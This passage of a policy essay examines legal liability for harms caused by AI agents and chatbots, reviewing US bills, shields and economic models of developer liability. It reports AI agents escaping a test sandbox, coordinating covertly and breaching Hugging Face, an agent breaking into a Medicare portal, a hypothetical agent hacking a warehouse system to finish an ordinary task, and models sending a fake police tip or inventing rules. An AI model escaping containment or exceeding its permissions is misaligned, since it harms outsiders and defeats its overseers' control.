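There were users to hold responsible for Grok's images, even if pursuing them was impractical. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to the Australian technology publication Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

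A larger attack came to light the following month. On 16 July the model repository Hugging Face announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. On 21 July OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

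OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with some of the usual restrictions reduced, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models or software that its customers download. Such changes could have spread the damage much further.

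### Whom a rule about users would address

OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it was their user as well as their developer. A law aimed at users could therefore apply to it, but the most obvious one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would be hard to apply. This is the main federal hacking law, and it generally punishes people who *intentionally* get into a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff meant to run a test, and a court can't convict an agent, because it is not a person. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made this point about laws that require proof of intent at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised Illinois SB 3444, fears that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable"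 (quoted in Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

Weil's warning is most convincing for criminal law. In a civil suit, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was negligent in how it isolated and supervised the test, without having to show that anyone intended an attack. But it would face the same difficulty as the scam victim, because the cost of investigating a break-in and replacing credentials may count as purely financial loss. A hospital whose patients died because an agent had disabled its equipment would not have that problem. Ohm was more hopeful than Weil about civil law in general. He told the senators that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used to hold AI companies accountable.

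Most of the shields described earlier would not have helped OpenAI here. The White House's limit and the Texas defence both depend on another person's misuse, and Ball's shield excludes a developer's own use. So if a legislature had adopted a shield and relied on user liability for everything else, Hugging Face could still have sued, but the law would not have given it a reliable claim.

The problem is worse when a customer runs the agent. Suppose the manager of a delivery company asks an agent to find out when a client's warehouse opens. The agent finds nothing on the warehouse's website, so it breaks into the staff system and reads the rota. It also corrupts some records, and the warehouse closes for two days. The manager asked for something lawful and had no reason to expect a crime, so a rule against using AI to hack would not apply to her.

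She might be negligent if she had given the agent passwords and permissions it didn't need. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to restrict what their agents can do, have people oversee them and settle liability in contracts with the supplier. But a contract between the delivery company and the developer doesn't require either of them to pay the warehouse, and a manager who followed all this advice would probably have done nothing wrong.

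*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper arguing that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. California's AB 316 already follows that principle, but it helps the warehouse only a little. It stops both companies from using the agent's autonomy as an excuse, but the warehouse still has to prove that one of them was at fault, and each can blame the other. Eastland notes that both the developer and the business that deploys an agent shape how it behaves.

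### The administration's answer

When the Trump administration turned towards liability in the autumn, it targeted developers. Stanciuc reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September that the best way to secure safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". This is hard to reconcile with the March framework's limit on the states, unless Bessent meant only agents acting alone.

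On 9 October a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to remedy "any and all harm". Anthropic had just revealed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during a test. Eastland reports that the group threatened consequences but did not specify them.

Quick disclosure matters for liability because nobody can sue over a break-in without knowing whose agent did it. Australia waited about three months to find out about the Medicare portal. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, Ohm told the Senate hearing that existing law did not require AI companies to report when someone hacked their frontier models or hostile forces exploited them. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research, wanted companies to preserve agents' written reasoning, which could help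 a court determine whether an instruction, a design flaw or both had led to an attack.

Some bills that followed the Hugging Face incident address control but not compensation. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would impose duties of care and loyalty on companies that supply shopping agents and similar tools. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill leaves open whether the consumer, seller, platform or supplier bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

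### Bills on who pays

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the federal hacking law to cover agents. At the hearing, Hawley called agents "a product" and said that people who make one recklessly should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. The AI LEAD Act, which he wrote with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, had already proposed classifying AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

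According to 葉, the newer bill would make an operator liable if the operator knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

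Roll Call, reporting on Hawley's plans before the announcement, described the developer's test as "reckless design". "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so it covers a developer that never thought to check, which recklessness usually does not. Every leading developer now tests its models for hacking ability, so knowledge would be easy to prove under either version, and the main question in most trials would be whether the safeguards were reasonable.

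Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act goes further. It would hold developers accountable for harms caused by their agents, according to her press release, which Targeted News Service carried. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability. The warehouse would have to prove that the agent caused its loss, but not that the developer had done anything wrong.

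Ohm also recommended strict liability, but for a narrower set of injuries. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he suggested applying it to developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI causes serious injury or death. For other losses, he proposed letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking law. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) summarizes a bill that the campaign group wants states to adopt. The bill would limit strict liability to catastrophic harm and to developers of frontier models. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could never argue in its defense that its model "acted on its own".

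| Law or proposal | Who could be liable | What makes them liable |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law today | The person who hacks | Intentional access without permission |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operator | Knowing that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer | Lack of reasonable safeguards, if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
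| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm by its agent, even if it took reasonable care |
| Ohm's proposal | Developer and deployer | Serious injury or death from an AI cyber incident, without proof of fault |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developer of a frontier model | Catastrophic harm by the model, without proof of fault or a defect |

The warehouse would probably have no claim against the delivery company under Hawley and Murphy's bill, because the manager did not know what the agent would do. Its claim against the developer would depend on the developer's safeguards. If the developer had trained the model to stay out of private systems, tested it thoroughly and monitored it in use, a court might find those safeguards reasonable, in which case the warehouse would bear the loss even though it did nothing to cause the attack.

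Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the question is practical. OpenAI was deliberately testing the agents' hacking skills and had every reason to expect them to look for weaknesses, but they still escaped. That could mean that OpenAI was careless or that careful companies will sometimes fail as well, and under the CLAIM Act a victim would not have to find out which.

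Strict liability also has drawbacks. If the delivery company had ignored the developer's warnings and given the agent passwords to its clients' systems, it would be more to blame than the developer, yet a law that mentions only developers might make the developer pay all the damages. Congress could avoid this by letting the developer recover a share from a careless deployer, as the EU's product liability rules let one manufacturer recover from another. Open-weight models are harder to deal with, because a developer that published its weights two years ago cannot monitor or correct a stranger's agent and may not be able to tell whether the agent still contains much of the original model.

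Most Republicans at the September hearing were wary of new rules for a different reason. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. The White House had also just persuaded AI executives to sign safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that voluntary commitments would not be enough. The executives who signed accepted that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, but the commitments would give the owner of the warehouse no legal basis to sue.

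## What a shield does to the incentive to prevent harm

The main objection to shielding developers is that a company has less reason to spend money preventing harms it never has to pay for. Economists have studied this problem in accidents, gun sales and online fraud. Their work mostly supports the objection but also shows how liability can drive a useful product off the market.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

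Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute used the idea of the least cost avoider to argue that firms using general-purpose models should be responsible for how they use them. Haykel starts from the same idea and reaches the opposite conclusion about AI agents. He argues that developers control an agent's design, training data and safeguards, while most users have neither the technical knowledge nor much control over how it behaves. Both can be right, because which party can prevent a harm at the least cost depends on the harm. For example, a lawyer can check a citation more easily than the developer can, but she can't stop the model from inventing citations.

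Deliberate misuse is an awkward case for this test. In theory, the fraudster in the opening example is the cheapest person to hold liable, and the law already makes fraudsters liable, but liability influences only people who expect to pay.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage has only $30,000 to lose, so he will tend to take less care than he should. Let *x* be the cost of his precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *L* the loss it causes. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. If he is strictly liable, indifferent to risk and owns only *y*, which is less than *L*, he will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead.

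Say a $2,000 precaution would reduce the chance of that accident from 10% to 5%. It would save $5,000 of expected damage, so he ought to take it. But it would reduce what he expects to pay by only $1,500, from $3,000 to $1,500, so he won't. Shavell found this problem milder under negligence, because a person who takes proper care then owes nothing. The precaution would save the man the whole $3,000, so he would take it.

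*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) extends the analysis to products that customers use to injure other people, such as guns. Hay and Spier conclude that if customers can pay for all the harm they do, they alone should be liable, because they will then be careful and pay extra for safer products. If customers can't pay in full, the manufacturer should in the simplest case cover the shortfall, because otherwise nobody in the market has a good reason to want the product to be safe. They add that a rich customer who will probably escape responsibility behaves much like a poor one. An anonymous fraudster is also likely to escape responsibility, and he would prefer a chatbot without safeguards.

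*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models an online platform that can watch for wrongdoers and charges firms for access to its users. Some of the firms are harmful, such as fraudulent advertisers. If those firms had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would stay away, and the platform would not need to be liable. If they can't pay and the platform isn't liable either, the platform earns the same fee from a harmful firm as from a safe one, so blocking a harmful firm only loses it money. A chatbot company shielded from liability is in much the same position when it closes a scammer's $20-a-month account.

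A liable platform would charge more or spend more on detecting harmful firms. Higher prices help only if the harmful firms are the ones that leave. Hua and Spier also find that the best amount of liability may be less than the full shortfall, because a platform liable for all of it may spend too much checking its customers.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the general point to AI. When several parties could each reduce a harm, a rule that protects one of them from any loss encourages that party to invest too little in preventing it.

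### A $1 million safeguard

Suppose that misuse of a chatbot costs victims $10 million a year, and that a safeguard costing $1 million a year would prevent 60% of that harm. Suppose also that courts can make users pay for only a tenth of the harm they cause, because most of them are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

The safeguard would be a net benefit to society, since it costs $1 million and prevents $6 million of harm. But if only users are liable, the developer saves nothing by installing it. Without the safeguard, victims recover $1 million from users and bear the other $9 million themselves, compared with the $3.6 million they would bear if it were installed.

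A developer liable for negligence has a reason to buy the safeguard. A court could easily find it careless to leave out a $1 million measure that prevents $6 million of harm. After collecting a tenth from users, victims could claim the remaining $5.4 million of the preventable loss from the developer. Once the developer installs the safeguard, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the harm that still occurs. Negligence liability therefore prevents most of the harm here but leaves some victims uncompensated.

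This result assumes that victims can win in court. If the developer expects to pay less than about 19% of that $5.4 million, skipping the safeguard is cheaper. For scams, the rule on purely financial loss could easily push the expected payment below that level, and a shield would then change little. A shield would matter more for physical injuries, where victims have stronger claims.

The result also assumes that the developer has money. A start-up with $500,000 will not spend $1 million to avoid a claim, however large the claim. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) identifies this problem among companies that sell AI legal services, many of which are young and have limited funds.

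Finally, a court has to recognise that a careful developer would have adopted the safeguard, even though every rival's product may lack it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case about tugboats, in which the court asked which precautions were reasonable, not which were common. It adds that a developer's public commitments can help victims, because a company that has acknowledged a risk and promised to follow a safety standard will find it harder to argue that the standard was unreasonable.

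### When liability removes a useful product

Strict liability would help the remaining victims but could lead the developer to withdraw the chatbot. The developer would have to pay for the $4 million of harm that the safeguard can't prevent, less anything users contributed. Even if users paid their tenth, it would owe $3.6 million. If it earns only $3 million a year after buying the safeguard, it would lose money and withdraw the chatbot. If the chatbot is worth $50 million a year to lawful users beyond what they pay for it, they would lose that $50 million in order to prevent $4 million of harm to victims.

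| Who is liable | What the developer does | Harm per year | Loss left with victims | Lawful users' $50 million benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | Skips the safeguard | $10 million | $9 million | Kept |
| Users, and the developer if negligent | Buys the safeguard | $4 million | $3.6 million | Kept |
| Users, and the developer without proof of fault | Withdraws the chatbot | None from this chatbot | None from this chatbot | Lost |

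The last row depends on the developer being unable to raise its prices. People who gain $50 million from a chatbot could easily pay another $1 million between them. But a developer can't charge more for weights it gives away, and it may lose customers if rivals abroad face no liability. The row also leaves out wrongdoers who would switch to another model, so the saving for victims might be well below $4 million.

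Higher prices can also drive away harmless buyers, as Hay and Spier show with an example. A product costs $10 to make. Of every hundred buyers, 99 harm nobody and value the product at $12.99. The other one values it at $310.01 and causes $300 of harm that he can't pay for. If only buyers are liable, the product sells for $10 and everybody buys it. If the manufacturer is liable, it has to add $3 to the price to cover the average harm. At $13, the harmless buyers stop buying. The price then has to rise to $310 to cover the harm caused by the one remaining buyer, who still buys the product.

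Those numbers are extreme, but the pattern is plausible for AI. A criminal who makes thousands of dollars from a chatbot will pay more for a subscription than a student who uses it for homework. Hay and Spier find that if harmful users are instead the ones who leave when prices rise, making the manufacturer pay the shortfall works better than holding only users liable.

Lawsuits are also expensive. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report that for every dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. At that rate, paying victims $3.6 million would require at least another $3.6 million in legal expenses. Negligence suits are costly too, but fewer should succeed against a developer that has bought the safeguard.

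Negligence does best of the three rules in the table, and it would still do best under a fairly wide range of numbers. It does badly if courts often get the standard of care wrong. For example, a developer that expects juries to find it negligent whatever it does will behave as if liability were strict.

### What could take the place of liability

Supporters of a shield can reply that developers have other reasons to prevent harm. Each of these reasons works in some circumstances.

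Polinsky and Shavell think that market forces, such as reputation, and regulation often make product liability unnecessary for widely sold products. They add that studies of such products found no measurable gain in safety from liability. This is the best evidence against the objection that a shield weakens the incentive to prevent harm, but it concerns injuries to customers.

Polinsky and Shavell see a stronger case for liability when the victims are people other than the firm's customers. A pizza parlour will lose business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

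AI companies have fixed products after embarrassing publicity. Haykel describes how Amazon updated Alexa in 2021 after the assistant suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. A Chevrolet dealership's chatbot went offline in 2023 after agreeing to sell a $70,000 car for a dollar. In 2025 the coding company Cursor apologised and issued refunds after its support chatbot invented a rule and customers cancelled their subscriptions.

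All three companies had a customer or their own money to protect. The scam victim is a stranger to the chatbot company, like the pedestrian hit by the pizza van. If she blames anyone besides the fraudster, it may be her bank.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) offers some support for relying on the market. In its economic model, one developer supplies several competing businesses, and competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the level of investment that maximises the industry's profit may be far too low for people outside the industry.

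A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic tool unless the developer agrees by contract to pay for its errors. That works when the buyer has good lawyers and bears the loss itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that contracts between a developer and a deployer do not protect the person harmed. Customers may also get poor terms. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, companies selling AI legal services frequently use contracts to limit what they owe.

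An insurer that expects to pay for accidents may insist on precautions, as a regulator would. But developers buy liability insurance because someone might sue them, so a shield removes much of their reason to buy it. In Shavell's analysis, companies with few assets also buy too little cover, because part of the premium would pay for losses they would not have borne without insurance.

Insurance can also make a company careless. In Shavell's example, an insurer that can't tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators can't reward good training, so the plant has less reason to provide it. Requiring insurance helps when insurers can observe how much care a company takes. But it can also shut out companies with few assets, as Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

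Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more hopeful about frontier AI. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the paper. He thinks insurers could do the most good on catastrophic risks, where overconfidence and the race for market share distort developers' decisions. He favours requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned.

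Trout doesn't expect such an insurance scheme to appear without legislation. He also finds that it works best when liability doesn't depend on fault or when the law channels liability to one party. The scheme would therefore supplement developers' liability, and a shield against that liability would undermine the insurance.

A rule requiring the $1 million safeguard would prevent as much harm as negligence liability does in the example, without lawsuits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that minimum safety standards raise safety investment, whether they apply to the developer or to the businesses it supplies. Regulation is the best substitute for liability when a regulator knows which safeguard to require and can check that companies use it.

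Hay and Spier doubt that regulators will often know what changes are feasible, because manufacturers usually understand this better. Regulators also need enough staff, and the EU's AI Office began enforcing its rules on models with a very small team. To replace negligence with regulation, a legislature would have to create a much better-funded regulator than the AI Office. The White House framework proposed no new regulator.

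A doctor or lawyer who checks a model's work can prevent harm in the developer's place, as the RISE Act assumes, but only when the professional can see the mistake. Professional duty also doesn't protect people harmed by a criminal's use of a model, because the criminal has no professional licence to lose.

### Evidence from earlier shields

Section 230 is hard to evaluate because it took effect in 1996, before many of the companies it now protects existed. Some of them do much more than the law requires. Hua and Spier note that LinkedIn uses software and staff to remove scams, and that Amazon employs scientists and investigators to detect fraud.

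According to the Federal Trade Commission, consumers reported losing more than $1.2 billion in 2022 to fraud that started on social media, more than through any other method of contact. The figure shows that platforms' voluntary efforts left a large problem, but not how much smaller the losses would have been if the platforms had been liable.

*Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) concludes that economics does not justify a broad shield for platforms, because platforms can profit from bad actors and software can now do much of the monitoring. Earlier accounts neglected both reasons. They apply to a company that runs a chatbot and collects subscriptions, but apply poorly to a developer that has given its model's weights away. Henderson and colleagues found that Section 230 may give more protection to companies that leave harmful text alone than to those that try to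 improve it, and a shield for AI could repeat this fault.

Congress made protection from copyright liability conditional. The internet provider Cox cut off very few subscribers despite receiving a great many copyright notices, which suggests that such conditions can achieve little, though Cox is only one company. Still, a legislature that offers AI developers a safe harbour for having a misuse policy should expect some of them to write the policy and rarely apply it.

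In 2018 Congress narrowed an existing shield, Section 230, by passing the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The act also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution, and it let some victims sue.

Three years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). It reviewed criminal cases from 2014 to 2020, looked at 27 websites and interviewed officials. Prosecutors had brought at least 11 cases against people who ran such sites, but only one under the new crime. They told GAO that the law was new and that older statutes worked well. By March 2021 no court had awarded restitution or damages under the new provisions, and the one person who had sought damages had lost.

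Many sites moved their servers and domain names abroad. Investigators found it harder to gather evidence, partly because they had lost Backpage, which had dominated the market and generally answered their legal requests. But federal agents had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law, and GAO could not separate the effects of the seizure from those of the law.

The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group that criticises FOSTA, cites a study of sex workers after the law passed. About 72% of participants had become less financially secure, and nearly 34% reported more violence from clients. The seizure of Backpage may also explain some of these changes.

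FOSTA is a useful warning that liability can push illegal activity elsewhere. If liability made American chatbots stricter, some criminals would switch to foreign services or downloaded models, and the police would lose the account records that a company like OpenAI holds. But a large AI developer can't leave as easily as the sites that moved abroad after FOSTA, because its customers and offices are in the United States. FOSTA also barely tested whether the threat of paying damages for negligence makes a company more careful, because its new crime requires intent and prosecutors hardly used it.

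In 2005 Congress protected gun manufacturers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. That law is closer to the White House's proposal than Section 230 is, because it protects the maker of a tool when a buyer uses it to commit a crime.

Hay and Spier observed in the same year that such suits had generally failed even without a shield. The law therefore mostly removed the threat of liability rather than actual liability. Any comparison of gun safety before and after 2005 would have to account for this, and might understate the effect of a shield in a field where victims had been winning.

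The gun law also has exceptions that let victims sue a seller for negligent entrustment, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico tried to use the second exception in the case it lost in 2025. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook school sued the gun maker Remington over its marketing and settled for $73 million in 2022. The White House's limit has no written exception for a developer that knows a particular user is dangerous, although a company that runs a chatbot often knows more about its users than a gun maker does.

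### Lawsuits and AI safeguards since 2025

Some AI companies have added safeguards while facing lawsuits. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and a week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. In October, while *Garcia* and similar suits were pending, Character.AI said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

The timing suggests that the suits helped, but both companies were also facing bad publicity and questions from regulators. xAI restricted Grok's image editing after governments threatened to act, so pressure from officials may have mattered more in that case than the prospect of paying damages. A shield would leave some of that pressure in place, since parents could still complain to newspapers and the Federal Trade Commission could still investigate. But these cases attracted unusual attention. A company has much less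 to fear from the press when its product harms one unknown person, and a lawsuit may be that person's only recourse.

### Bills that put liability on developers

Unlike a shield, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, according to his office. The comparison fits the Raine family's case better than crimes against strangers, but the bill covers both.

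Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for distributing a product in a defective condition that was unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill does not prescribe how companies must develop their systems.

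The bill counts financial injury as harm, which would remove one of the scam victim's main obstacles. She would still have to show that the developer was careless or its model was defective, and that this caused her loss. To claim defective design, she would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as one that included the $1 million safeguard.

The developer could still be liable after buying the safeguard, because strict liability would apply even if it had taken "all possible care". But a model isn't defective just because a criminal used it, so the developer would not automatically owe the remaining $4 million. The bill is therefore less likely to drive the chatbot off the market than the pure strict liability in the example.

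If a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place, which would give a business building a product on an obscure foreign model a good reason to check who made it. No similar rule makes the developer pay a missing user's share. When the developer and user both contribute to a harm, each is liable for the portion its own conduct caused, so a court might leave the scam victim uncompensated for the fraudster's portion. Hay and Spier's analysis suggests that this gap matters most.

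The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a 2026 model bill for the states that is separate from the institute's bill on catastrophes, comes closer to filling that gap. If a defect in a frontier model causes harm, the victim could collect the whole amount from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause, meaning a close enough cause in law. Whoever paid could then seek contributions from the others. Even if a judgment against a fraudster abroad is worthless, the loss would fall on the developer rather than the victim.

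| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Most software that uses algorithms to make or assist decisions | Frontier models only |
| Foreseeable misuse | Can make a defective model's developer strictly liable | Courts consider whether safeguards resist attempts to get round them |
| If the user can't pay | The developer may owe only its own portion | The developer can owe the full amount |
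| Contracts | Can't waive victims' rights or unreasonably limit liability | Can't waive victims' rights or make customers cover the developer's liability |
| Other state claims | Survive unless they conflict, and states can add stronger protections | Survive |

The model bill would also require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have helped the victim. Under negligence law, a company might avoid creating evidence of what its model can do. The record-keeping requirement reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since a test that nobody ran leaves no record. Under the bill, however, courts would also have to consider whether the developer tested the model properly before release.

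Open-weight developers would face the greatest risk. Under the model bill, a developer does not count as a model's manufacturer if someone else substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. But this exemption doesn't cover alterations that the developer knew or should have known its release would enable. Developers know that people strip the safeguards from downloaded models, so they could remain liable for copies they can't monitor, correct or recall.

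That liability can't improve a model already in circulation, but it could make the developer test the next one more carefully. It could also make the developer stop publishing weights, which would deprive lawful users of them too. The bill treats companies that host frontier models as distributors, so repositories could also be liable. Section 230 might protect them, though, because federal law overrides state law.

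Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports that some critics fear the Senate bill would stifle innovation, while others find its standards too vague to guide companies. Another objection it raises is that it is hard to prove a system was defective when sold if it keeps learning afterwards.

The law firm's main concern is that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law. Retroactive liability might be fair to victims such as the families already suing OpenAI, but incentives can't justify it, because developers can't go back and add safeguards. According to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, the bill was still in committee in mid-2026. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.
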